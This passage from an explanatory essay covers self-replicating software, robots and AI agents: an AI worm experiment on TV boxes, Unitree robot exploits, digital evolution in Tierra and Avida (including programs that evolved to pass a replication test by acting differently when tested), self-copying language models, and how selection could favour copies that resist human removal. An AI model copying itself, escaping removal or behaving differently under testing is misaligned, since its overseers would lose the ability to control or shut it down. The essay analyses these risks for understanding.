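The worm's dependence on that server is the most serious problem for the claim that it replicated itself. By Pan and colleagues' definition, a copy must do everything the original does and must not depend on it. The simulated Android devices could not run GLM-5.2, so the copies on them could not have continued without the server. Anthropic's main warning was that a replicator on household devices would have no central point where people could switch it off, but switching off the server would have stopped this worm.

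The test's lack of a login matters less. It exaggerates how easily a worm would get into any particular device, but many real devices are poorly protected. Kimwolf's two million devices show that criminals get into cheap TV boxes in very large numbers, so an AI worm would probably not need exceptional hacking skill to find hosts.

Kurtzer's point about instructions matters most if the worry is that an AI system will decide to escape, because an experiment in which people told it to spread is no evidence of that. It matters less if the worry is that somebody will release a worm that nobody can recall. The instruction is realistic in that case, because the person releasing the worm would give the same one.

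Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do, which seems fair. Pan's agents copied themselves when people gave them a computer, Palisade's Qwen agents broke into computers that people had weakened, and Anthropic ran a small model on cheap boxes. These are most of the pieces of a replicator that could run on household devices, but no single system in these studies combined them. Anthropic's test used machines without a login, so even a small model that matched GLM-5.2 there would still have to get into real devices on its own and stay on them.

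### Robots that could infect other robots

Some robots have poor security, which could let malicious software spread between them. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in popular robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of two four-legged models and two humanoid models. According to the researchers, an infected robot could then find and take over others nearby, "creating a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention".

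The published demonstration only made a robot restart and did not show an attack spreading between robots. Unitree said on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* added that any real spread would depend on how owners had set up, updated and used their robots.

A later disclosure came closer to robot-to-robot infection. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme described new flaws in Unitree's G1, a humanoid that costs about $20,000. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one compromised G1 could use the same attack on others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far an infection would spread in a warehouse with dozens of robots. In July, Unitree had closed the route into other owners' robots, but *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid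 Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) could not confirm that any version of the robot's built-in software fixed the remaining flaws.

People wrote the code in both cases, and it did not need a language model to spread, so a robot worm of this kind would resemble Morris's worm more than Palisade's agents. It could still do physical harm. Laflamme warned that an attacker could alter the software that controls the movements of a G1, which weighs about 90 pounds, or disable its collision detection. Makris was concerned that police in Nottinghamshire were testing one of the four-legged models affected by the 2025 flaw.

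A worm that copied a new controller onto every robot in a warehouse could quickly change what all of them did, much as robots in embodied evolution spread controllers when they meet. But the worm would not increase the number of robots, because making more would still require a factory. It would stop spreading when it ran out of vulnerable robots, and the owner could in principle wipe each machine and reinstall its proper software.

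## Can self-copying software evolve?

A worm or an AI agent that copies itself exactly can spread, but it can't evolve. The computer viruses of the 1980s did not evolve, but they inspired researchers to write programs that would. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) says that Steen Rasmussen was the first to add mutation to self-copying programs, but that so many of the mutants were unstable that he could not run proper experiments. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, succeeded a year later with a program called Tierra.

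### Tierra and Avida

Tierra is a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes starting it with a single 80-instruction program that could only reproduce. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end, works out its length, and reserves a free block of memory that size. It then copies itself there one instruction at a time and releases the copy to run independently.

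Tierra gives each program small slices of processor time in turn. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. Tierra is designed to miscopy about one instruction in every 1,000 to 2,500 and to change random bits elsewhere in the memory. It doesn't score programs, but those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

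Parasites appeared because of an error in one marker. Each marker is a pattern of four instructions that do nothing, written here as 0s and 1s. The pattern 1110 marks the end of the program, and 1100 marks the start of its copying routine, about halfway along. A single mutation turned 1100 into 1110, so the mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45. Its offspring had no copying routine, so they should have been unable to reproduce.

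But programs in Tierra can run each other's code, although they can't overwrite it. When the short program searched for a copying routine, it found one in a neighbour and used it. The short program also had much less to copy, and Ray later estimated in *parasites* (1996) that such programs could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts.

Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around this resistance. Later, hyper-parasites evolved that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so from then on the parasite used its processor time to copy the hyper-parasite. Ray had designed none of this. He had expected to spend years adjusting the system, but Lehman and colleagues report that complex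 communities appeared the first time it ran without crashing. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger.

Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety. He thought programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might become worms or viruses that were hard to eradicate, because their code would keep changing. Programs evolving inside Tierra were no more dangerous than a text file. He also doubted that evolution would get far in real machine code, where almost any random change breaks a program, so he gave Tierra a small language that tolerates changes better.

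In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida, which is similar but gives extra processor time to programs that perform calculations chosen by the researchers. The researchers therefore influence which programs reproduce without picking the parents. The hardest calculation in one experiment was testing whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. Lehman and colleagues report that programs able to do this evolved in about half of the populations, and that they used from 17 to 43 instructions to do it. In two cases, an ancestor had carried a mutation that halved its fitness but made a later, useful mutation possible.

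In another Avida experiment, more relevant to safety, Ofria wanted to prevent programs from evolving faster replication. He had the system test each mutant in isolation and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always used the same input numbers, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

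Ofria then randomised the inputs, but the programs evolved to do only some of the time the calculations that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting any running program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. These programs could not have understood that anyone was testing them. The test removed the programs that behaved the same way everywhere, and the remaining ones filled the memory. Any safety test that an evolving population faces repeatedly could have the same effect.

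Digital organisms have nevertheless stayed fairly simple. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that systems like Tierra do not support open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new things indefinitely. In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025) found that no virtual system had yet met all her requirements for life, which include open-ended adaptation. Barricelli made much the same complaint about his numbers in the 1950s.

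### Self-copiers from random code

Ray wrote the first program in Tierra himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could appear without a designed ancestor. They started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. Programs in this language can overwrite themselves and whatever is next to them, so both halves could change.

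In an experiment by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They took over about as often when the researchers turned random mutation off. They did so within the first 128 rounds in only three of 1,000 runs, so the starting programs rarely included a copier that went on to take over. The researchers concluded that most copiers arose because programs ran and rewrote one another.

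Some of the same Google researchers have since revised this conclusion. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect a copier as soon as it appears, without waiting for it to take over. The interacting programs produced their first copier after about 5 million tests on average. Completely random programs took 29 million, but random programs in which half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier, although a copier needs it to spread.

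Self-copying programs appear easily only in languages where a very short program can copy itself. The shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in the language SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, and in a modified version of the language it was 25. None appeared by chance in either version, which is unsurprising, since there are about 10⁶⁰ different strings of 25 bytes.

Self-copying programs appeared in simulations of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080, so real machine code is less of an obstacle to them than Ray feared. This doesn't mean that viruses will arise spontaneously on laptops, because modern operating systems normally stop one program from overwriting another, and the experiments required such overwriting.

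### A language model that trains its offspring

The AI agents in the replication tests copied the files that held their weights. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, looked for ways a language model could reproduce with inherited variation. In the main method, the offspring inherits a piece of text from its parent, which Hintze calls the genome.

1. A model receives the prompt "Let there be life!" and produces the genome.
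2. A sandboxed program called *the box* runs the genome as Python code. The code builds a new network and trains it to reproduce the genome.
3. The box gives the new model the same prompt, and whatever the model produces is the next genome.

As in von Neumann's design, the same description is used twice, here as instructions for building the offspring and as the text the offspring learns to repeat.

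The mutations come from the way language models produce text. For each position, the model gives every possible byte a probability, and the box picks one at random according to those probabilities. A well-trained model gives the correct byte nearly all the probability, but over a long text an unlikely byte sometimes comes up. If each byte is correct with probability q, then

chance of an exact copy = q^L,

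where L is the number of bytes in the genome. The first genome had 1,791 bytes, and 14 of its first 20 offspring were exact copies, which corresponds to about one wrong byte in 5,000.

The other six were sterile, because nearly any change to working code breaks it. For example, one mutation in this lineage made the code save the new model under a misspelt name, so the box couldn't find it. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. In one mutant the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

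To test whether selection could improve such a replicator, Hintze started with one that copied itself poorly. Its network had only about 27,000 weights and learned so slowly that just 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 comment lines that controlled settings such as network size and the *learning rate*, which is how far each training step changes the weights. Damage to one of these lines changed a setting slightly but did not break the program.

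The population had 100 members, and each could spend 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training the member's own network used some of these, and each offspring cost another trillion, so

number of offspring = 40 − training cost in trillions, rounded down.

The starting replicator used 15.6 trillion for training and could have 24 offspring, of which about 1.3 would be exact copies. The box picked 100 at random from the pooled offspring for the next generation.

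Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. The population nearly failed at the start, with only 7 to 12 working members in generations one to three. Two mutations then spread, each of which disabled two settings lines by deleting the line break between them. One made the network slightly wider and the other raised its learning rate. All 88 working members of the last generation had inherited both mutations.

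An earlier run had ended in extinction because the box selected parents for fast training without counting their working offspring. A mutant that had destroyed its own settings barely trained its network, so it was extremely fast, and it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. Without an outside score, this mutant would have been harmless, because a sterile program leaves no descendants. The extinction was therefore the result of a breeder's mistake in choosing what to reward, as when rewarding speed produces towers that fall over.

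### Adaptation and drift

Hintze next tested whether a replicator could evolve to do something besides copying. The genome also carried a controller for a simulated agent that had to catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. The agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so a single reading was not enough to tell narrow blocks from wide ones, and the agent had to remember earlier readings. The controller was a table of 64 letters, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory. Each letter stood for one of 12 combinations of a movement and a new memory state, which gives about 10⁶⁹ possible tables.

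The first controller handled 47.5 per cent of the test blocks correctly. Within eight steps, the lineage did better than any controller without memory could, and at step 107 it handled every block correctly. This took 75 minutes on one graphics processor and required only about 2,000 offspring.

This is less impressive than it sounds. The original genome contained a routine that made offspring vary mainly in the controller, by about four letters each, so most mutations did not touch the code needed for copying. The box also bred the offspring, choosing which to continue with according to their scores. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm working on the table alone improved about as fast. The language model let the controller travel inside a replicator, but it did not improve the search.

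Anything that selection did not reward gradually decayed. An Ambrose Bierce story in one lineage's comments shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 and lost its title. Selection in that lineage rewarded copying accurately with few resources, and the amount needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The network also lost its attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate words to one another, because copying did not require it. Another lineage began with 100 facts and could answer a question about each. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of the facts, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

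In the block-catching experiment, a mutation damaged even the routine that varied the controller. From step 97, that routine could no longer write three of its 12 letters. A safety instruction stored in such a genome would presumably decay too, unless offspring that lost it left fewer descendants.

### When the weights themselves mutate

Training a new network in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried letting a model copy its weights directly, with small random changes. The model had 10,761 weights and produced a program that copied them, altered a few and saved the result. Offspring inherited the altered weights. The program also contained a controller for the block-catching task, and models whose controllers scored higher were likely to have more offspring.

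Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. None came close to a perfect controller. On average, working members improved from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent and then stalled.

Most populations died out at the highest mutation rate, which changed about one weight per copy. The copying code made up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 bytes, so a random change that had any effect usually damaged that code rather than the controller. Harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them.

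Twelve other populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a mutation inserted "#0" into the line of code that altered the weights. Python treats everything after a # as a comment, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. These models had an immediate advantage because none of their offspring were broken mutants, and they took over even though they could no longer improve. When Hintze tried to prevent this by barring any model identical to its parent from reproducing, all 80 new populations died out.

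Hintze argues that perfect copying may limit evolution in language models generally. Selection tends to favour accurate copying. No living organism copies itself perfectly, but a model can by copying a file.

### Teaching a larger model

Hintze's evolving models had learned almost nothing except their own genomes. The last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small but real language model with 0.6 billion weights. It had been trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text, far too much for its genome to contain. Instead, the genome had the parent generate a large amount of text, then trained a new network to match the parent's predictions of that text.

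After 2 billion tokens of this teaching, the child copied the genome almost perfectly but had learned much less of everything else. On a set of standard tests, it had about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. It did worst on knowledge that rarely appeared in the parent's own writing. Hintze estimated that even 100 billion tokens might raise the child to only about 41 per cent of the parent's advantage, although the data are too limited to be sure that it would level off there.

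This poor copy took about two days to make on an H200, a data-centre chip, and cost $100 to $200 in rental. Better copies, each taught with 10 billion tokens, would take at least ten days apiece, and producing a population of 100 would occupy a high-end consumer graphics card for about four and a half years. Copying Qwen3-0.6B's weights as a file would take very little time and lose nothing.

Qwen3-0.6B also could not write the genome, so Hintze had to train it to. Five of the nine flagship models that received a description of the task wrote a working genome, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion weights. None of the 18 mostly smaller models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. So the smallest model that could write a working genome without such training was 45 times as large as Qwen3-0.6B, which already took too much compute to breed.

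### Agents that rewrite their own code

Random changes to code or weights usually do damage, but a language model can change a program deliberately. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this ability in *Darwin Gödel Machine* to improve AI agents that write software. They started with one simple agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In each round, an agent studied the logs of its own failures on programming tasks, proposed an improvement, and edited its own code to create a new agent. The edits changed only the harness, which is the code around the model, such as the tools for editing files, and left the model's weights the same.

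The original agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing software bugs. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same changes raised its score from 19 to 59.5 per cent.

People chose the programming tests used to judge the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, whereas Tierra's programs did not need anyone to judge them. A fixed program, which the agents could not alter, stored every agent that could still edit code and picked the parents, favouring high scorers that had few offspring so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore an evolutionary algorithm in which the parents design the mutations, and it stops when someone stops the program.

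People who control the tests can still score the wrong things. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox and found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warned that if the tests omit safety, each generation could score higher while becoming less safe.

*Hyperagents* (2026) describes later systems whose agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to produce new versions of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. Hintze's sterile replicator shows why measuring descendants could make sense.

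### Small controllers, large models and acquired changes

Hintze warns that a small replicator bred to exploit a security weakness, instead of to catch blocks, is within reach. That seems possible, but catching blocks is unusually easy to evolve because each extra block raises the score a little. An attempt to break into a computer often fails with no partial score, so selection can't favor the attempts that came closer. Such a replicator would also need a host that runs unknown code and lets it train a network. It wouldn't need much intelligence, though, since a table of 64 letters was enough to catch blocks.

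The results for large models are more reassuring. Copying their weights exactly produces no variation, teaching offspring is slow and loses knowledge, and random changes to the weights broke even a tiny model. An escaped agent that copied itself to thousands of computers would probably multiply without its weights evolving.

This could change if copies inherited what their parents had learned. Biologists call this *Lamarckian* inheritance, and it is rare in nature. A blacksmith's children, for example, do not inherit the strong arms he developed through work. A model could copy its weights exactly and then train the copy further on a collection of text, which it would also pass on with changes. The copy would keep nearly all of the parent's knowledge, and each generation would need only a short training run. Hintze considers this the main remaining route for large models but did not test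 it.

Self-copying agents could also evolve without changes to their weights, which would take even fewer resources. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by editing their harness, and in Zhou and Freeman's experiments at Anthropic, later copies did better at setting up a model because earlier ones had left them notes. An agent that spread by itself could pass on both. If some edits or notes led to more surviving copies, the population would undergo Darwinian evolution even if the weights were copied perfectly, because the inherited differences don't have to be random. Nobody in these studies combined the two, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine an outside program still selected the agents.

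Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analysed mathematically how much faster such evolution could be. In their model, everyone in a population chooses between two actions. One action succeeds with probability p in each generation and the other succeeds the rest of the time, and anyone who chose wrongly leaves no offspring. A lineage does best in the long run if a share p of its members choose the first action, since a lineage that always makes the same choice eventually dies out. If the share is f instead, the expected loss of growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

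p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Under ordinary Darwinian selection, a population adapts as members that already behave well become common, which can take very long if they start out rare. If members learn and pass on what they learn, this delay disappears. The population adapts even faster if members also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, provided they learn well enough.

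The extra speed helps only if the agents judge their variants correctly. Suppose p is 0.8 but the agents' own test rewards them for getting close to 0.5. Trying more variants will get them to 0.5 sooner, and their measured performance will keep improving on the way. But once there, their lineage will grow about 18 per cent less per generation than one that behaves correctly.

Lo and Zhao point out that natural selection can eventually correct such an error, because lineages with a better target outgrow the others. But selection favours only the behaviour that leaves the most descendants, which may not be what people wanted.

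## How fast could replicators multiply, and what would stop them?

Replicators can do harm without evolving, simply by becoming too numerous. If every copy goes on making copies at a steady pace, the population doubles at regular intervals. A population that starts with N₀ members has

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

members after a time t, where T is the doubling time. One replicator becomes more than a million after 20 doublings, which take 20 days if T is one day and 20 years if T is one year.

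Doubling times vary widely. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that Slammer, a computer worm released that January, doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. Code Red, a 2001 worm, took about 37 minutes to double. The assembler in the table is an imagined machine, smaller than a living cell, that the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1986.

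| Replicator | Doubling time | Time from one to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, at its initial speed | 8.5 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| Drexler's assembler | 1,000 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 12 hours |
| A worm that doubles every two days | 2 days | 40 days |
| A factory that builds one copy of itself a year | 1 year | 20 years |

Removal works against this growth. A population that doubles every two days grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, each day. If people remove a share r of it daily, the factor becomes 1.41 × (1 − r), which is below 1 only when r is more than about 29 per cent. With T in days, the share that people have to exceed is

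1 − 2^(−1/T).

To keep a population that doubles weekly from growing, people would have to remove about 9 per cent of it each day. The Slammer worm at first grew about 130-fold a minute, so people would have had to clean more than 99 per cent of the infected computers every minute. Removing too few replicators slows growth but doesn't stop it. If people removed 20 per cent a day, a population that would otherwise double every two days would still double every 5.6 days.

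Growth also slows as replicators use up whatever they need. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes this with the logistic equation from population biology,

growth rate = R × N × (1 − N/K),

where R is the birth rate minus the death rate when resources are plentiful, and K is the largest population the environment can support. While N is small, growth is almost exponential. It is fastest when the population reaches half of K, and then it tails off.

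Some limits on replicators' growth are physical, such as the supply of energy or the number of vulnerable computers, and apply even if nobody is watching. Others require people to notice the replicators and act, for example by cutting off their supply of parts. A physical limit guarantees that growth will stop, but the replicators may do enormous damage before they reach it.

### Grey goo

Drexler's assembler would build things atom by atom, including copies of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints his calculation from *Engines of Creation* (1986). A replicator of a billion atoms that handled a million atoms a second would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds. In ten hours it would build 36 copies working alone, but if every copy also built copies, there would be more than 68 billion. They would weigh a ton in less than a day.

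Drexler pictured this replicator in a bottle of chemicals, where it would soon run out of material. But he warned that tougher replicators that could live outdoors might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became famous as *grey goo*.

Robert Freitas, who had earlier helped to plan NASA's lunar factory, estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Living things contain enough carbon for about 10¹⁵ kilograms of such machines. One replicator would need about 109 doublings to reach that mass, which would take three hours if nothing slowed it down.

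Several things would slow replicators down. If carried by the wind at ten metres a second, they would need nearly a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, although someone who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. The designs Freitas considered also used much more sulphur than living things contain, which might make copying up to 41 times slower.

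Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, so converting the whole biosphere would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Released over 20 months, that heat would add about 5 per cent to the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and warm the surface by about 4 °C, which he thought climate scientists would notice immediately. Replicators that finished in about two weeks would heat the surface to the boiling point of water. Much slower ones would be harder to detect from their heat, but they would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

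This argument depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. At 10, replicators could finish in about two months with the same 4 °C of warming. At 0.1, which Drexler thought possible in theory, they could finish in about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that came close to such efficiency. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, also questioned Freitas's assumption that all the waste heat would force the replicators to operate at higher temperatures.

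In Freitas's most alarming case, solar-powered replicators build themselves out of air and form a dust that blocks sunlight. Existing instruments would detect them once they blocked 1 per cent of it, but they double so quickly that they would block all of it three and a half hours later. A detector a million times more sensitive would add about ten and a half hours of warning. Once the sky was dark, the shortage of light would stop exponential growth, and the replicators would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Freitas proposed catching them with nets towed by tiny robots that could not replicate. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day, so on his figures the sky would go dark well before the first sweep ended.

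He was nevertheless optimistic about defence, because destroying a machine is usually easier than building one. If a defender needs ten seconds to find and disable a replicator that takes 100 seconds to copy itself, one defender can keep a population of ten replicators from growing. He also imagined about 10²¹ microscopic robots inspecting every cell on Earth, apart from bacteria, roughly once a year.

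The programmer Hal Finney pointed out that such a fleet would be far harder to build than the replicators it was meant to stop. By the time it was ready, he wrote, "gray goo could have wiped out the world ten times over". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, quoted this with approval, along with Finney's remark that Freitas's replicators were less efficient than green plants. These objections are strong because Freitas gave the defenders very advanced technology and the attackers a rather crude version of it, and his heat limit depends on that assumption. In their later book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle still thought replicators could be countered, but conceded that developing and deploying the defences would take significant effort.

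A more reassuring argument is that nobody needs to build such replicators. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarises a paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that non-replicating systems would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules. A factory supplied with purified chemicals and electricity would not need equipment to digest leaves.

Manufacturing capacity can grow exponentially without free-living replicators. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes tiny robotic arms that build more arms on two surfaces, doubling in number until the surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside, so they could not multiply elsewhere.

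This makes an accident much less likely but doesn't stop anyone from building free-living replicators on purpose. Freitas also thought grey goo was very unlikely to arise purely by accident. He expected it to require a long, deliberate effort, or experiments meant to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps with evolutionary algorithms.

### Large robots

Robots can have short doubling times too, as long as somebody supplies the parts. At Cornell, a robot made of four Molecubes copied itself in two and a half minutes. At that pace, one robot would become a million in 50 minutes, but the researchers would have had to supply more than four million cubes.

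If imported parts arrive at a constant rate, wear limits the number of robots. If enough parts arrive for 20 new robots a year and each robot lasts five years, the population levels off at 20 × 5 = 100, however fast the robots can assemble one another. If people stop the deliveries, the last robot wears out within about five years.

Robots that salvaged chips and motors from cars and household appliances would have a much larger supply that would be harder to cut off. They would still run out eventually if they couldn't make these parts themselves.

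Even a factory that made all its own parts could run out of room. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a formula for square factories that cannot move and build copies edge to edge. From the third round onwards, the number of factories after n rounds is

2n² − 6n + 8,

because only factories at the edge have space to build. Twenty rounds produce 688 factories instead of a million. Starting from several widely separated sites would postpone this slowdown.

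Large replicators would probably also be slow, and therefore unattractive to investors. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests that skilled operators might have to guide a seed factory remotely for 2 to 20 years while it grew, and that the factory could be nearly obsolete by the time it was finished. Slow growth would give people more time to notice a factory expanding without permission. A factory that mines its own metal is hard to hide on Earth, though perhaps easier to overlook on an asteroid.

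### The Slammer worm

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It was only 376 bytes long and travelled in a single packet. Each infected computer sent copies to random internet addresses without waiting for replies. Code Red had waited for a response from each address it tried, which made it much slower.

The measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds is roughly what this method should produce. Early on, each copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second. About 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable computers, so a copy would find one about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds. Moore and colleagues thought the true number of vulnerable computers might be considerably higher than 75,000, which could explain the difference.

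If Slammer had kept up its initial pace, it would have reached 75,000 computers in less than two and a half minutes. But it soon slowed, because its copies competed for network capacity and increasingly tried computers that were already infected. It still infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

Slammer carried no destructive instructions, so the damage came from the sheer number of copies. Their traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. This is the software version of the locust problem that Eiben and colleagues described for robots.

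Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was quick by human standards. This relieved the networks but came too late to limit the infection. Network capacity and the number of vulnerable computers stopped Slammer from growing further. Owners could have reduced that number in advance by installing a fix Microsoft had already published, but many had not.

### Why a slow worm could be hard to remove

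Zhou and Freeman expected the number of copies of a small AI model spreading across household devices to take days to double, tens of thousands of times longer than Slammer took. Their figure is a forecast, whereas researchers measured Slammer's growth in a real outbreak. The slow pace may be partly because models run slowly on cheap hardware. A model spread across 15 television boxes, as in their experiment, would produce only about 34,000 tokens a day, and it would have to use those tokens to plan its attacks and fix its mistakes.

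Hardware requirements also lower the maximum number of copies. If each copy of a model needed 15 devices, a network as large as Kimwolf, with about two million devices, could hold about 133,000 copies. Starting from one copy, filling the network would take 17 doublings, or 34 days if each doubling took two days, so people would have weeks rather than minutes to respond.

But they would have to notice it first. People noticed Slammer because it clogged the internet. A later article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), pointed out that a worm could instead go quiet once it had infected every vulnerable computer. If Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, experts might have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. A slow worm could stay inconspicuous from the start, particularly on television boxes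 that still play films normally.

Removal would then have to continue for a long time. If infections double every two days, holding them at two million means cleaning nearly 600,000 devices a day. Cleaning 40 per cent a day would shrink the population, but about 100 infected devices would remain after 60 days. If removal stopped then, the worm would be back to two million in about four weeks. The last hundred may also be the hardest to find, so keeping up the same percentage could take more effort as the numbers fall.

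Cleaning a device without fixing its flaw leaves it open to reinfection. Fixing the flaw permanently reduces the number of devices a worm can infect, and also slows any worm that spends most of its time searching for victims. If owners repaired three-quarters of the vulnerable devices, a two-day doubling time would become eight days, and removing a little over 8 per cent of infections a day would reverse the growth. Repairing that many devices would be difficult if the makers of cheap devices never issued a fix.

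The worm has no central off switch, but the way it obtains its model might be a weak point. According to Zhou and Freeman, it could carry its weights from device to device or download them again from a public website. The website's operators could block those downloads if they recognised them, but this would not affect a worm that carried its own weights.

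## Would selection favour machines that escape human control?

Removing most of a population of replicators can make the rest harder to remove. If some were already better at evading removal, and their offspring inherit that ability, a larger share of the next generation will have it. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in this way. In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that AI systems could become resistant to human control by the same process. Critics soon replied that people breed AI much as they breed dogs.

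### Evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues call AI *evolvable* if its components, its learning rules or the conditions of its deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. A program doesn't have to copy itself for this to happen. People might reuse one version, train it further or merge it with another because it works better, and that version's traits would then become more common, as The Brighter Side of News explains in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

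Under *breeder conditions*, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, for example, evolve better instructions for language models using tests that programmers choose. Under *ecosystem conditions*, nobody makes these choices, and whatever spreads becomes common, as the parasites in Tierra did.

Müller and colleagues were mainly worried about ecosystem conditions, where they expect selection to produce cheating, parasitism and deception. None of this requires intention or even intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. AI could therefore become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. It might not need to manipulate anyone, since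 a successful replicator would sooner or later divert resources that people need. As cyanobacteria spread, their photosynthesis changed the Earth's atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life.

In April they did not think this had begun. They wrote that no known agent could fully replicate itself, that people still maintained the systems, and that most of the relevant research took place in sandboxes. They also thought breeder conditions were less likely to lead to catastrophe.

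### Selection for resistance

Müller and colleagues argued that any imperfect control will select for whatever evades it. For example, if 1 per cent of 10,000 running copies of an AI worm resist removal completely, and each round of removal deletes 90 per cent of the others, resistant copies will make up about half of those left after two rounds.

| Rounds of removal | Resistant copies | Other copies | Resistant share |
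|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | About 10 | 91% |

If p is the resistant share at the start and k is the share of the others that each round removes, then after n rounds

resistant ÷ others = p/(1 − p) × 1/(1 − k)ⁿ.

With k at 0.9, the ratio grows tenfold each round.

Three rounds have still reduced 10,000 copies to about 110, so the removal has worked for now. But if the survivors grow back to 10,000 in the same proportions, about 9,100 will be resistant, and the next round will delete only 8 per cent of the population, compared with 89 per cent in the first round.

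More thorough removal selects for resistance faster. If each round deleted 99 per cent of the non-resistant copies, resistant ones would make up half the population after a single round. But thorough removal would also leave fewer copies in which new kinds of resistance could arise, so the faster selection is not a reason to remove copies less thoroughly.

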